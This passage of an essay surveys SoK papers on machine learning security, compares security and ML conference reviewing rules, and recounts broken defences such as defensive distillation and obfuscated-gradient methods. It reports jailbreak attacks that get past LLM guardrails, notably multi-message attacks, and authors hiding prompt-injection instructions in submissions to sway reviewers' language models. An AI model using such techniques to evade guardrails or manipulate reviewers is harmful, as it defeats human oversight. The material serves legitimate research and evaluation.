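- compelling evidence for or against a belief that researchers in the area have long held
- a convincing and comprehensive new taxonomy of the area

New research results don't count towards acceptance. The reference list doesn't count towards the page limit, which helps authors who have to cite hundreds of papers.

In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers*, the *Journal of Systems Research* (JSys) asks for insights that readers couldn't get by reading the individual papers. For example, a survey of attacks on spam filters might describe 20 attacks and give the success rate that each team reported. A researcher writing an SoK paper might notice that some teams assumed the spammer could send test messages and others assumed the spammer couldn't, run all 20 attacks under both conditions, and find that the attack with the highest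 reported success rate owed its lead to the test messages.

The boundary between systematization papers and surveys isn't sharp, because a good survey also explains its subject. In their *ACM Computing Surveys* article on privacy attacks against machine learning, Rigaki and Garcia (2023) discuss why models leak information as well as how attackers extract it.

### One threat model for the whole system

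None of the symposium's SoK papers from 2013 to 2020 was about attacks on machine learning systems. From 2021 to 2024, the symposium published at least one SoK paper a year on the security or privacy of these systems, starting with a paper on speech recognition that Nicolas Papernot co-wrote.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already published a more general one, *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), at EuroS&P, the symposium's European counterpart. In the preprint, *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), they complained that research was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with little shared vocabulary. One of them, Arunesh Sinha, helped organize AISec in 2017, when the organizers made a similar complaint.

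The threat model covers the whole system around a learning algorithm. In a self-driving car, a camera records the road, software turns the recording into pixels, a model recognizes a stop sign, and the car brakes. An attacker could put a sticker on the sign, alter the digital image, corrupt the model or tamper with its output. Each point of attack has its own difficulties. For example, an attacker who can only alter the sign often has to make a larger change, because the change must survive being photographed.

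Papernot and colleagues divided attacks by whether they take place during training or during inference, when the finished model is in use. Huang and colleagues had earlier made the same division with the terms "causative" and "exploratory". During training, an attacker may be able to read the data, add to it, alter it or, in the most powerful case, change the learning algorithm itself. During inference, attackers differ mainly in what they know about the model and whether they can query it. An attacker may aim to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, as in traditional computer security, or to violate privacy.

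Systematization papers set theoretical results beside experimental ones. An old theorem about learning from corrupted data states that a learner can keep its error down to ε only if the attacker controls no more than a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For an error of 10%, that share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The theorem assumes the worst possible attacker. In an experiment by Biggio and others, an attacker who changed labels at random had to change about 40% of them to do serious damage, while one who chose the labels more carefully had to change about 30%.

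Papernot and colleagues' most useful conclusion about attacks at inference time was that an attacker can get around any defence that makes a model's mistakes harder to find but doesn't correct them. One such defence is gradient masking, which hides the gradient an attacker would follow. The attacker can instead query the protected model, train a substitute on its answers, and build adversarial examples on the substitute, many of which also fool the original. Papernot and others had used this method to make a commercial image classifier misclassify 84% of altered inputs without access to its internals.

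The preprint ends with a "no free lunch" theorem. Let L be the lowest average loss (a measure of error) that any model of a given type can achieve when there is no attacker. Let q be the probability that an attacker is present, and α the extra loss that the attack causes even to the model of that type best suited to withstand it. Then

average loss ≥ L + qα.

If the loss is the error rate, L is 5%, α is 20 percentage points and an attacker is present half the time, no model of that type can have an error below 15%. A more complex type of model may do better if the attacker doesn't design a new attack for it, but it needs more training data. With a fixed amount of data, it may fit the examples too closely and do worse on new ones. Papernot and colleagues therefore saw a tension between accuracy and resistance to attack.

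The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of α as damage that no model of the chosen type can avoid, so it is less informative than it looks. Papernot and colleagues left open the hard question of when such attacks exist.

### Which guarantees are worth having

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for proving that small changes to an input can't alter a network's answer. In *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) covered both verification, which produces the proof, and robust training, which produces networks that are easier to verify. Wong and Kolter's prize-winning 2017 defence included both verification and robust training. The symposium published the SoK paper in 2023, with results up to August 2022.

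The taxonomy first separates complete verification methods from incomplete ones. When a complete method fails to verify an image, an adversarial example must exist, but when an incomplete method fails, the network may be safe and the method too imprecise to prove it. Li and colleagues also separated deterministic methods, whose guarantees are certain, from probabilistic ones, which have a small chance, such as 0.1%, of certifying an image they shouldn't. Nobody had yet designed a method that was both complete and probabilistic.

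The most practical complete method is branch and bound. It calculates rough lower and upper limits for the smallest lead that the correct label can have under any permitted change. The image is safe if the lower limit is above zero and unsafe if the upper limit is zero or less. Otherwise, the method picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative and examines the two cases separately, which makes the limits more precise. It repeats this until it has an answer. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so 20 rounds can produce more than a million.

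Interval bound propagation, an incomplete method, is much faster. If a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and the method passes this range to the next layer. It loses information because it treats every value as independent. If a later unit subtracts two values that always rise and fall together, their real difference may never change, but the method still calculates a wide range. These errors accumulate over many layers.

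Li and colleagues tested more than 20 methods with one set of tools. Complete verification was the best choice for small networks. On larger ones it took too long, and methods like Wong and Kolter's, which replace the network with a simpler approximation, usually did best. For large photographs, only methods based on smoothing gave useful guarantees. Most of these add random noise to many copies of a picture and take the network's most common answer. The best published results were:

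| Images | Permitted change per pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | Highest share certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.1% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 38.2% |

The MNIST results are close to the limit of what is possible, since a change of 0.5 could turn any digit into a plain gray square. In 2017 Wong and Kolter had certified about 94% of digits for changes of 0.1. The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker, and an engineer who wanted guarantees would have to accept lower accuracy. For changes of 8/255, the best defences without guarantees classified more than 65% of pictures correctly under strong attacks.

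The benchmark also showed that a network trained for one kind of proof often looks weak when verified with another, so a low certified score may reflect a poor match between training and verification rather than a vulnerable network. On small and medium-sized networks, however, complete verification ranked ordinary defences in the same order as strong attacks did, which offers some reassurance to researchers who can only test by attacking.

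The guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Li and colleagues cite two teams that used rounding errors to fool supposedly complete verifiers. Li and colleagues also make a comparison well suited to a security conference: all these methods replace a network with a simpler description of its behaviour, much as program analysis researchers do when they check ordinary software.

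### Comparing attackers who have the same advantages

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, did for attacks what Li and colleagues had done for proofs. Their co-authors included David Evans and Yuan Tian, both keynote speakers at the Deep Learning and Security workshop, and the paper appeared at SaTML in 2024. They collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by the attacker's situation:

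- whether the attacker can query the target before the real attack
- whether the target returns only a label, scores for the most likely labels, or scores for every label
- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

They found no attacks for 12 of the 24 combinations in their table. These gaps cover ordinary situations. For instance, no attack assumed that the attacker had plenty of data that only partly resembled the target's, although an attacker can easily download millions of general photographs but can rarely get a hospital's scans. Only one attack had been designed for a target that returns scores for just the most likely labels, as many commercial services do.

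Suya and colleagues tried to fill such a gap by adapting an attack from a neighbouring cell, the Square Attack, a leading method that normally uses the scores for every label. Their version, which used only the top score, easily beat the one existing attack for that situation but mostly lost to an attack that used only the label. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so neither top-score attack can have made good use of the score.

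The taxonomy also exposed an unfair comparison. The paper introducing ODS-RGF had reported that the attack needed fewer queries than the Square Attack. But ODS-RGF used four models similar to the target, while the Square Attack used none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four models. They built adversarial examples on these models, tried the examples on the target, and ran the Square Attack only on the images where the examples failed.

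| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without similar models | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with similar models | 100% | 117 |

The improved baseline needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did. Suya had published the idea behind this baseline before ODS-RGF appeared, so the result favours his own earlier work, and the designers of ODS-RGF could have made the same comparison.

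Researchers usually compared attacks that never query the target after the same number of optimization steps, although some attacks take much longer per step. After 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM performed slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But it was nearly twice as fast, and when Suya and colleagues gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images, it performed better. They recommend comparing attacks by running time, which is closer to what a real attacker would care about, though they acknowledge that running time depends on the hardware.

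They also recommend running attacks until success levels off. A researcher can check the target to find the best moment to stop, but a real attacker without access to it has to guess. In their tests, the altered images fooled the attacker's own models almost at once, while success against the target kept rising long afterwards. Against one specially hardened target, success peaked after about ten steps, but the attacker's own measurements didn't show it.

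### Guardrails around language models

Companies often protect a language model with a guardrail, a separate program that checks prompts or replies and blocks harmful ones. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) classified guardrails along six dimensions, including when they act, whether they examine single words or whole conversations, and whether they need access to the model's internals. They then tested 13 configurations against nine jailbreak attacks. Their overall ranking gave equal weight to five measures: how many attacks succeeded, how many got past the guardrail itself, added delay, extra memory use, and false alarms on harmless prompts.

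| Guardrail on Llama-3-8B | Average attack success | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 1 |
| Llama Guard, checking replies | 22.5% | 2 |
| SelfDefend, checking the prompt's intent | 15.0% | 3 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 12 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 13 |

The guardrail that stopped the most attacks came last in Wang and colleagues' ranking because it was slow and used a lot of memory. The guardrail ranked second barely reduced attacks. Wang and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the application, and their separate measurements are more useful than the ranking. A bank, for example, could reasonably ignore memory use. Five of the six authors had also helped design SelfDefend, which came third, so it matters that they released their code.

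Attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than with no guardrail. The whole increase came from one attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages. Its success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. X-Teaming, another multi-message attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most guardrails. Wang and colleagues had expected guardrails that examine both sides of the conversation to work better, but these also failed.

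X-Teaming was also one of three attacks in the study that adapted to the guardrail. Three others used the same prompts against every target, and the remaining three were tailored to the language model but not to its guardrail. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues criticized largely the same practice of testing defenses with attacks that don't adapt to them. The lower success rates in the table therefore probably overstate how well a guardrail would protect against someone who had studied it.

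Other systematization papers have criticized a whole line of research. At SaTML in 2025, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues presented *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*.

### Whether machine learning conferences had room for this

SoK papers have spread widely within security. *Other Conferences with SoK Papers* lists 29 other venues that have taken them, including AISec since 2012, SaTML since 2023 and USENIX Security since 2024. NDSS began taking them in 2026, according to *SoK Papers in NDSS*. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CCS are not on the list.

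Machine learning researchers could publish parts of such work elsewhere. Surveys usually went to journals, as the Berkeley group's taxonomy of attacks did in 2010. NeurIPS has a track for datasets and benchmarks, which published WildGuard, one of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested. In 2024 ICML added a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field and don't need new results.

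A position paper resembles an SoK paper that challenges a belief, but the standard of evidence is different. Suya and colleagues could have argued in a position paper that researchers compare attacks unfairly, but that paper could have omitted the survey of 164 attacks and the rerun of ODS-RGF, which make their case convincing. Finding another venue for the paper by Li and colleagues would have been even harder, because its taxonomy suits a journal and its tests suit a benchmark track, even though each is more useful with the other. A main conference might have accepted it as ordinary research, but the reviewers would probably have asked what was new.

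It is less clear whether researchers in both fields cite SoK papers. The people who write them certainly read both literatures. Suya and colleagues searched the four main security conferences, the three main machine learning conferences and several others. They also cite the SoK papers by Papernot and by Li, but their paper is also an SoK paper with security researchers among its authors. The guardrail paper's 97 references include many from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but none of the three older SoK papers discussed here. A citation count wouldn't settle the question, because it combines both fields. Someone would have to sort the citing papers by venue, and even then it would be hard to classify authors like Papernot, who publish in both.

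## Reviewing rules at security and machine learning conferences compared

Suppose a paper presents a slightly better way to fool image classifiers. The attack changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 and lowers a well-defended classifier's accuracy to 44%, compared with 46% for the best earlier attack. The paper doesn't name anyone who would want to fool this classifier. A security conference might reject the paper without a review, while a machine learning conference would probably review it like any other submission.

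### The written rules

The table compares the rules of two security conferences, IEEE S&P 2027 and USENIX Security 2027 (whose rules are still preliminary), with those of two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027.

| | IEEE S&P | USENIX Security | NeurIPS | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of main text | 13 | 13 | 9 | 9, then 10 from the discussion onwards |
| Submission rounds a year | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
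| Early rejection after the first reviews | Yes | Yes | None scheduled | None scheduled |
| Authors' reply | One of two kinds, chosen by the committee | One week | Up to 10,000 characters per review, then discussion | Two weeks of public discussion |
| Changes to the paper before the decision | Only material that reviewers request | None scheduled | None, but replies may contain new results | Allowed until the discussion ends |
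| Wait after a rejection | One year from submission | Must skip the next round if rejected in the first | None stated | None stated |
| Published reviews | A summary for accepted papers | None mentioned | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors agree | All papers |
| Ethics | Required field on the submission form | Appendix recommended | Required checklist | Statement recommended |
| Telling a company about a flaw | By the deadline for the authors' reply | Before submission, or justify the delay (2026 guidelines) | Follow the system owner's procedure | Not in the author guidelines |
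| Code and data | Strongly encouraged | Required, or an explanation | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Papers per author | 6 per round | 7 per round | No limit in the handbook | 20, or 1 for some newcomers |
| Authors' use of AI | Disclose and justify | Allowed, with full responsibility | Describe if important to the method | Required statement |

Reviewers at all four conferences are allowed to ignore appendices. Machine learning papers have only nine pages, so an author may have to put details of how they attacked their own defence in an appendix, where a reviewer can miss them. Security papers have 13 pages, but even that is not always enough, since Giovanni Apruzzese complained at Dagstuhl about unread appendices at security conferences.

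Security conferences have partly abandoned the major revision, which SaTML borrowed from them. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* ended it for the 2026 symposium, where authors could make only small changes to accepted papers, over two weeks. S&P no longer accepts papers conditionally. With each accepted paper, it prints a summary of up to 500 words that gives the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors can publish a reply of the same length, or address a concern and have a shepherd remove it from the summary.

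NDSS still relies heavily on major revisions. According to the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026), 142 of the 265 accepted papers went through one. At S&P, reviewers can ask for a missing test only during the reply period. If they reject the paper, the authors can't resubmit it to S&P until a year after they first submitted it.

ICLR lets authors revise the paper itself during the discussion. It also lets anyone with an account comment on a submission, though outsiders must use their real names. A researcher who sees a new defence could try to break it and post the result before the decision. This suits a field where other people's attacks are the best test of a defence, but two weeks may be too short to break one, and outsiders have no obligation to try.

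### Who counts as a qualified reviewer

Security conferences invite their program committees. The NDSS 2026 committee had 274 members, who each wrote up to 10 reviews in the summer round and up to 12 in the fall. Among large machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR publish rules that also require many of their authors to review.

At ICLR, every submission must have an author who reviews at least three papers, unless none of the authors qualifies. To qualify, a researcher needs one accepted paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which covers machine learning, language, vision, general AI and robotics. The list doesn't include SaTML or any of the four main security conferences.

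A security researcher with ten papers at CCS and none at a listed venue therefore doesn't qualify, and can submit only one paper on which no co-author qualifies. ICLR's program chairs acknowledge in a post explaining the limits that these may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers. Authors can ask the chairs to add venues to the list.

The chairs had a practical reason for the rule. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the program committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. But the rule also affects some people who would be especially good at reviewing attacks. Adding the main security conferences would be easy and would give ICLR more reviewers for this subject.

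Both fields now also have to deal with reviewers who use language models. The NeurIPS 2026 organizers planned an experiment in which each reviewer could use an approved model on some papers and no model on others. ICML allowed fairly broad use if a paper's authors consented. Authors can exploit reviewers' use of models by hiding instructions in a submission that tell the model to praise it, a form of prompt injection. ICML rejects papers for this, NeurIPS forbids it, and USENIX warned that it could reject papers for prompt injection or for files designed to crash a reviewer's PDF viewer.

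Security conferences have also adopted rules for authors from machine learning conferences. S&P based its generative AI policy on SaTML's 2026 policy, and SaTML had adapted its own policy from NeurIPS's the year before. S&P now asks for more disclosure than NeurIPS, which doesn't ask authors to document basic help with editing or code.

### How many papers get in

| Conference | Papers considered | Accepted | Share |
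|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P 2026, first round | 925 | 118 | 12.8% |
| IEEE S&P 2026, second round | 1,070 | 135 | 12.6% |
| NDSS 2026 | 1,481 | 265 | 17.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025, main track | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICLR 2025 | About 11,600 | 3,704 | About 32% |

The S&P figures are unofficial and come from *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by mohannadcse, a member of the program committee. The NDSS figures come from that conference's program chairs, and the rest are the totals the machine learning conferences announced for 2025.

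NeurIPS accepted about ten times as many papers in 2025 as S&P and NDSS combined did in 2026. Even if only a small share of its main-track papers were about attacks, they could outnumber all the papers at a security conference.

The acceptance rates are not fully comparable because they depend on which submissions are counted. The NDSS chairs calculated a rate of 17.9% after excluding papers that were off topic or broke the submission rules. Elsewhere in the same volume, the Internet Society counts almost 1,600 submissions and gives a rate of under 17%. A low rate may mean that reviewers are strict or that many authors submitted weak papers. It doesn't measure how well reviewers checked the papers they accepted.

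### What reviewers are told to look for

USENIX gives the most specific instructions on attacks against machine learning. Every paper on the subject needs a threat model that covers who the attackers are, which parts of the system they can attack, how general the attack is, and how practical it is. A paper on robustness must consider an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance. Robustness to ordinary noise in the data is out of scope, and the chairs reject out-of-scope papers without review.

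USENIX also decides what counts as machine learning security. It classifies an attack on a machine-learning phishing detector as web security, so phishing experts would be more likely to review it. The AISec organizers had complained that security researchers treated learning components as black boxes. Under the USENIX rule, a paper on such a component might go to reviewers who know phishing but have little experience testing models.

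The machine learning conferences give general criteria. ICML asks for clear claims, supported by reproducible experiments or sound theory. ICLR's chairs write that reviewers judge a paper's correctness and its significance, which the chairs describe as a matter of the community's taste. NeurIPS reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 6, on a form that has no question about who the attacker is.

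NeurIPS now lets authors label a paper's main contribution as a negative result, which might help researchers who break published defences. Reviewers then receive separate guidance on how to interpret the four scores, though NeurIPS warns that it expects a high standard from these papers.

mohannadcse's account shows how one security reviewer applied the criteria. Of the 20 papers mohannadcse reviewed for S&P 2026, the symposium accepted two. Many of the others had found real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but they read like descriptions of what the researchers had done. They often lacked a precise research question, or treated the threat model as a formality. One of the two accepted papers had a similar weakness, but the committee considered its vulnerabilities serious enough to publish anyway.

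This is one person's experience of about 1% of the submissions, and the papers covered all of security. But it suggests that the USENIX requirement for a threat model reflects a wider expectation among security reviewers. A paper with two vague sentences about an attacker could pass a chair's check that a threat model was present and still fail to satisfy reviewers.

None of these rules seems to require authors to test their defence with adaptive attacks, which Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017. A USENIX author has to describe the attacker but could describe one who doesn't know about the defence, and reviewers would have to object on their own initiative.

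Checks on code don't solve this problem. The NDSS artifact committee examined material from 114 of the 265 papers accepted for 2026 and awarded 70 papers a badge for reproduced results. But if the designers of a defence tested it with a weak attack, rerunning their code will reproduce the same misleading figure. Code is still useful to reviewers who have time to write a stronger attack.

### Advice for people who review defences

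In 2019, Carlini, Anish Athalye, Papernot and six colleagues, including Goodfellow, Kurakin and Madry, published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples. Reviewers in both fields would have known several of these names. The group wrote the guide for readers and reviewers as well as designers of defences. They called it a living document and invited other researchers to help improve it. Its recommendations don't bind any conference.

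They gave three reasons for studying these defences. The first is to protect a system against attackers. The second is to find out how badly a model can fail in the worst case, even if nobody is trying to make it fail. The third is to compare machines with people, who aren't fooled by the same tiny changes. The invented paper has no attacker, but it could still be useful for the second or third reason.

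Carlini and colleagues still want a precise threat model in every case, because readers can't tell whether a defence has failed unless they know which changes it was meant to withstand. They repeat Carlini and Wagner's advice about adaptive attacks and sharing code, and ask designers to release their trained models, report accuracy on ordinary inputs and give the settings of every attack they used.

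Some of their checks need only the results in the paper. For example, a designer might report these figures for a classifier that chooses between ten equally common labels:

| Largest permitted change per pixel | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 32 | 45% |
| 128 | 35% |

On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 128 is enough to turn every picture the same plain gray. No classifier can tell identical pictures apart, so its accuracy should fall to about 10%. The reported 35% means the attack missed changes that would have worked. It probably missed some at 8 steps too, so the 60% is probably too high.

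Reviewers should also be suspicious if an attack that takes one step works better than a similar attack that takes many, or if an attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can. In each case the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one, so the stronger attack must have gone wrong, often because of gradient masking.

Another recommendation is to count an input as misclassified if any of several attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on pictures 1 to 50 out of 100, and another on pictures 31 to 80. Each succeeds on 50 pictures, so a designer might report 50% accuracy. But an attacker can try both and fool the classifier on 80 pictures, which leaves an accuracy of 20%. The 2017 NIPS contest averaged scores over attacks, which hid a similar problem.

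These checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove that a defence works. A designer can run ten standard attacks, draw a plausible graph and still overlook the attack that exploits the defence's particular weakness. The checks are also harder to use on language models, because an email that carries a prompt injection has no setting that a reviewer could increase until the attack is certain to succeed.

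### The image attack at both kinds of conference

If the two researchers submit their paper to USENIX Security, the chairs can reject it as soon as they see that it has no attacker. Suppose the researchers add an attacker who wants to get a banned picture past a website's filter. The attack requires seeing inside the filter, which this person probably can't do. They may also be willing to change pixels by 30 steps instead of 8, as long as the picture remains recognizable. The website may also shrink uploaded pictures, which could undo the small changes.

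The researchers now have to rebuild the attack for a filter they can't inspect, and an improvement from 46% to 44% on a classifier they can inspect no longer matters much. If they test a real website, they should consider the cost to its operator and the risk to its users under the 2026 ethics guidelines. If they find a flaw, they should tell the operator before submitting the paper, or convince the reviewers that waiting is better. These changes take months and result in a different paper, though it may be a good security paper.

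At ICLR, the researchers can submit the original paper. Reviewers may ask for results on more classifiers and comparisons with other strong attacks, and the researchers then have two weeks and an extra page to add them. At NeurIPS, they could give the same results in their replies, but the decision would still be based on the original paper. A reviewer at either conference could also decide that an improvement of two percentage points is too small. If ICLR rejects the paper, the paper stays online with the reviews and the researchers' names.

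Some of these expectations are written rules, while others are customs or advice:

| Expectation | Where the paper meets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A clear application to security | IEEE S&P, USENIX Security | Written rule |
| A deliberate attacker and a practical attack | USENIX Security | Written rule |
| A threat model that shapes the whole study | IEEE S&P | Custom, reported by one reviewer |
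| Claims supported by experiments or theory | ICML | Written rule |
| More classifiers and more comparisons | ICLR, NeurIPS | Custom, since the rules only leave room for new results |
| A defence tested by someone who knows how it works | Both fields | Advice from 2019 |

Machine learning conferences treat a paper more fairly than USENIX does if it claims only to measure how fragile a classifier is, because USENIX would exclude it even if every result were correct. But researchers often want their work to sound important, and might write in the introduction that the attack threatens self-driving cars. USENIX would require them to explain how someone could make such small changes to the car's camera images, while ICLR would require this only if a reviewer thought to ask.

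### How reviewers decide, and how often they agree

Ananta Soneji and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had reviewed for the leading security conferences. Their paper, *"Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system"*, appeared at IEEE S&P in 2022 and takes its title from one of the interviews. They asked the reviewers open questions about how they judged papers and what they thought was wrong with the process, then looked for common themes in the answers.

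The reviewers broadly agreed on the qualities they wanted in a paper, such as novelty, but not on how to define or weigh them. Two reviewers could both reject a paper as "not novel", one because the attack resembled an older one and the other because its result was unsurprising. This disagreement makes it hard for authors to know what to fix. It also helps explain why USENIX would write down what a threat model must contain, which is easier to specify than novelty.

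Interviews can show how reviewers think they make decisions, but people don't always describe their own decisions accurately. Soneji and colleagues didn't have the interviewees review the same paper, so they couldn't measure how often reviewers disagreed. They also studied security in general, so the answers may not apply equally to papers on machine learning.

To measure how often reviewing committees disagree, the 2021 NeurIPS program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had about 10% of submissions reviewed by two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of the 882 papers in the comparison. The conference generally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, so taking part didn't lower a paper's chance of acceptance.

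A disagreement of 23% is large when most papers are rejected. Suppose that each committee accepts 230 of 1,000 papers and that they disagree on 230. Then 115 papers get in only with the first committee and 115 only with the second, so each committee would have rejected half of the papers the other accepted. The program chairs likewise concluded that a second round of reviewing at the real conference would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. Two committees that each picked 230 papers at random would disagree on about 354.

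NeurIPS had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, with 166 papers, and found a similar level of disagreement. Submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, apparently without making decisions much more arbitrary. They have more than doubled again since, and authors and reviewers can now use language models, so the 2021 figure may no longer hold.

The program chairs' analysis also suggested that accepting a smaller share of papers would make decisions more arbitrary. If that is also true in security, S&P's acceptance rate of about 13% should worry people who submit there. Early rejection could make decisions even more arbitrary, because two clearly negative reviews are enough to reject a paper in the first round at NDSS. But invited committee members may know the subject better and agree more often. The interviews covered only security and the experiment covered only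 machine learning, so they can't show which field's reviewers are more consistent.

The experiment also didn't test whether the committees were right. If both accepted a defence that someone broke a month later, they still counted as agreeing.

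## Defences that passed review and were then broken

When someone breaks a published defence, other researchers can reread the paper for what its reviewers missed. Some mistakes were hard to see at the time, while others were visible in the designers' own results.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016 IEEE S&P published defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network to make it harder to fool. Papernot and McDaniel, who later founded SaTML, were among its designers. The method changes the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw scores z into probabilities:

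probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The constant T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. The designers trained a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image, for instance 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. They then trained a second network of the same shape on those probabilities at the same temperature, and set T back to 1 before using it. They hoped the second network would fit individual images less closely and so have fewer blind spots.

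Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a distilled network misclassify MNIST digits as a label the attacker chose 96.4% of the time, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

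*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which appeared at IEEE S&P in 2017, introduced three attacks that succeeded on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fooling an MNIST network trained with defensive distillation took an average distortion of 2.2, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network, so the defence achieved very little.

### How a gradient disappears

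Distillation masked the network's gradients but did not remove its mistakes. The scores are divided by 100 during training, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the scores for all labels, and the total averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

An invented network with two labels shows the effect. Suppose that brightening one pixel slightly raises the wrong label's score by 0.1 in the ordinary network, and therefore by 10 in the distilled one:

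| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the right and wrong labels | 5 and 0 | 500 and 0 |
| Probability of the wrong label | 0.67% | About 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| The same probability after brightening the pixel | 0.74% | About 10⁻²¹³ |
| Changes of this size that make the scores equal | 50 | 50 |

An attacker of the ordinary network sees the probability of the wrong answer rise and continues in that direction. The probability also rises in the distilled network, but its values before and after the change are too small for the usual 32-bit numbers, so the computer stores both as zero. The attacker sees no progress and gives up, although the wrong answer is exactly as close as in the ordinary network.

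Dividing the scores by 100 again before computing the probabilities repairs the attack that Szegedy's team used. It doesn't repair the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why. Papernot and others later published a version of distillation that dealt with the numerical problems, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

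In the original tests on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at distillation temperature 1, 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. The rate fell because the attack itself got worse, but reviewers in 2016 could easily have thought the defence was getting stronger. Papernot and others had designed the attack themselves, and the stronger attacks that exposed the problem didn't exist yet.

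### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Two years later the problem was well known but still common at ICLR. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted that year whose defences claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a proof. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

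One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because such a small change has no effect, the gradient is zero. But brightening a pixel from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to 1, and enough changes like this can fool the network.

Athalye and colleagues got around the encoding by running each picture through the real defence but calculating the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function of roughly the same shape. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example. For defences that randomly altered the picture or the network, they averaged the gradient over many random versions, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with one of the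 ten detectors in 2017.

The results for six of the nine defences were:

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding or simplifying the picture first | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
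| Defense-GAN, which replaces the picture with a generated one | Not comparable | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Defense-GAN was only partly broken. Its basic idea failed completely, but flaws in how it searched for a replacement image made the attack harder.

The two defences that held both used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. The better known, by Madry and others, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 8 steps out of 255. Thermometer encoding with the same kind of training kept only 30%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool. Its designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack.

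Reviewers could have spotted the problem with thermometer encoding from its reported results. The designers reported 80% accuracy against an attacker who could see inside the network but only 67% against one who couldn't, although an attacker who can see more should be at least as effective. In two other papers, the designers had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. One team wrote that averaging over many random resizings would be "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues did essentially that to break the defence.

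### Thirteen more, nearly all with adaptive tests

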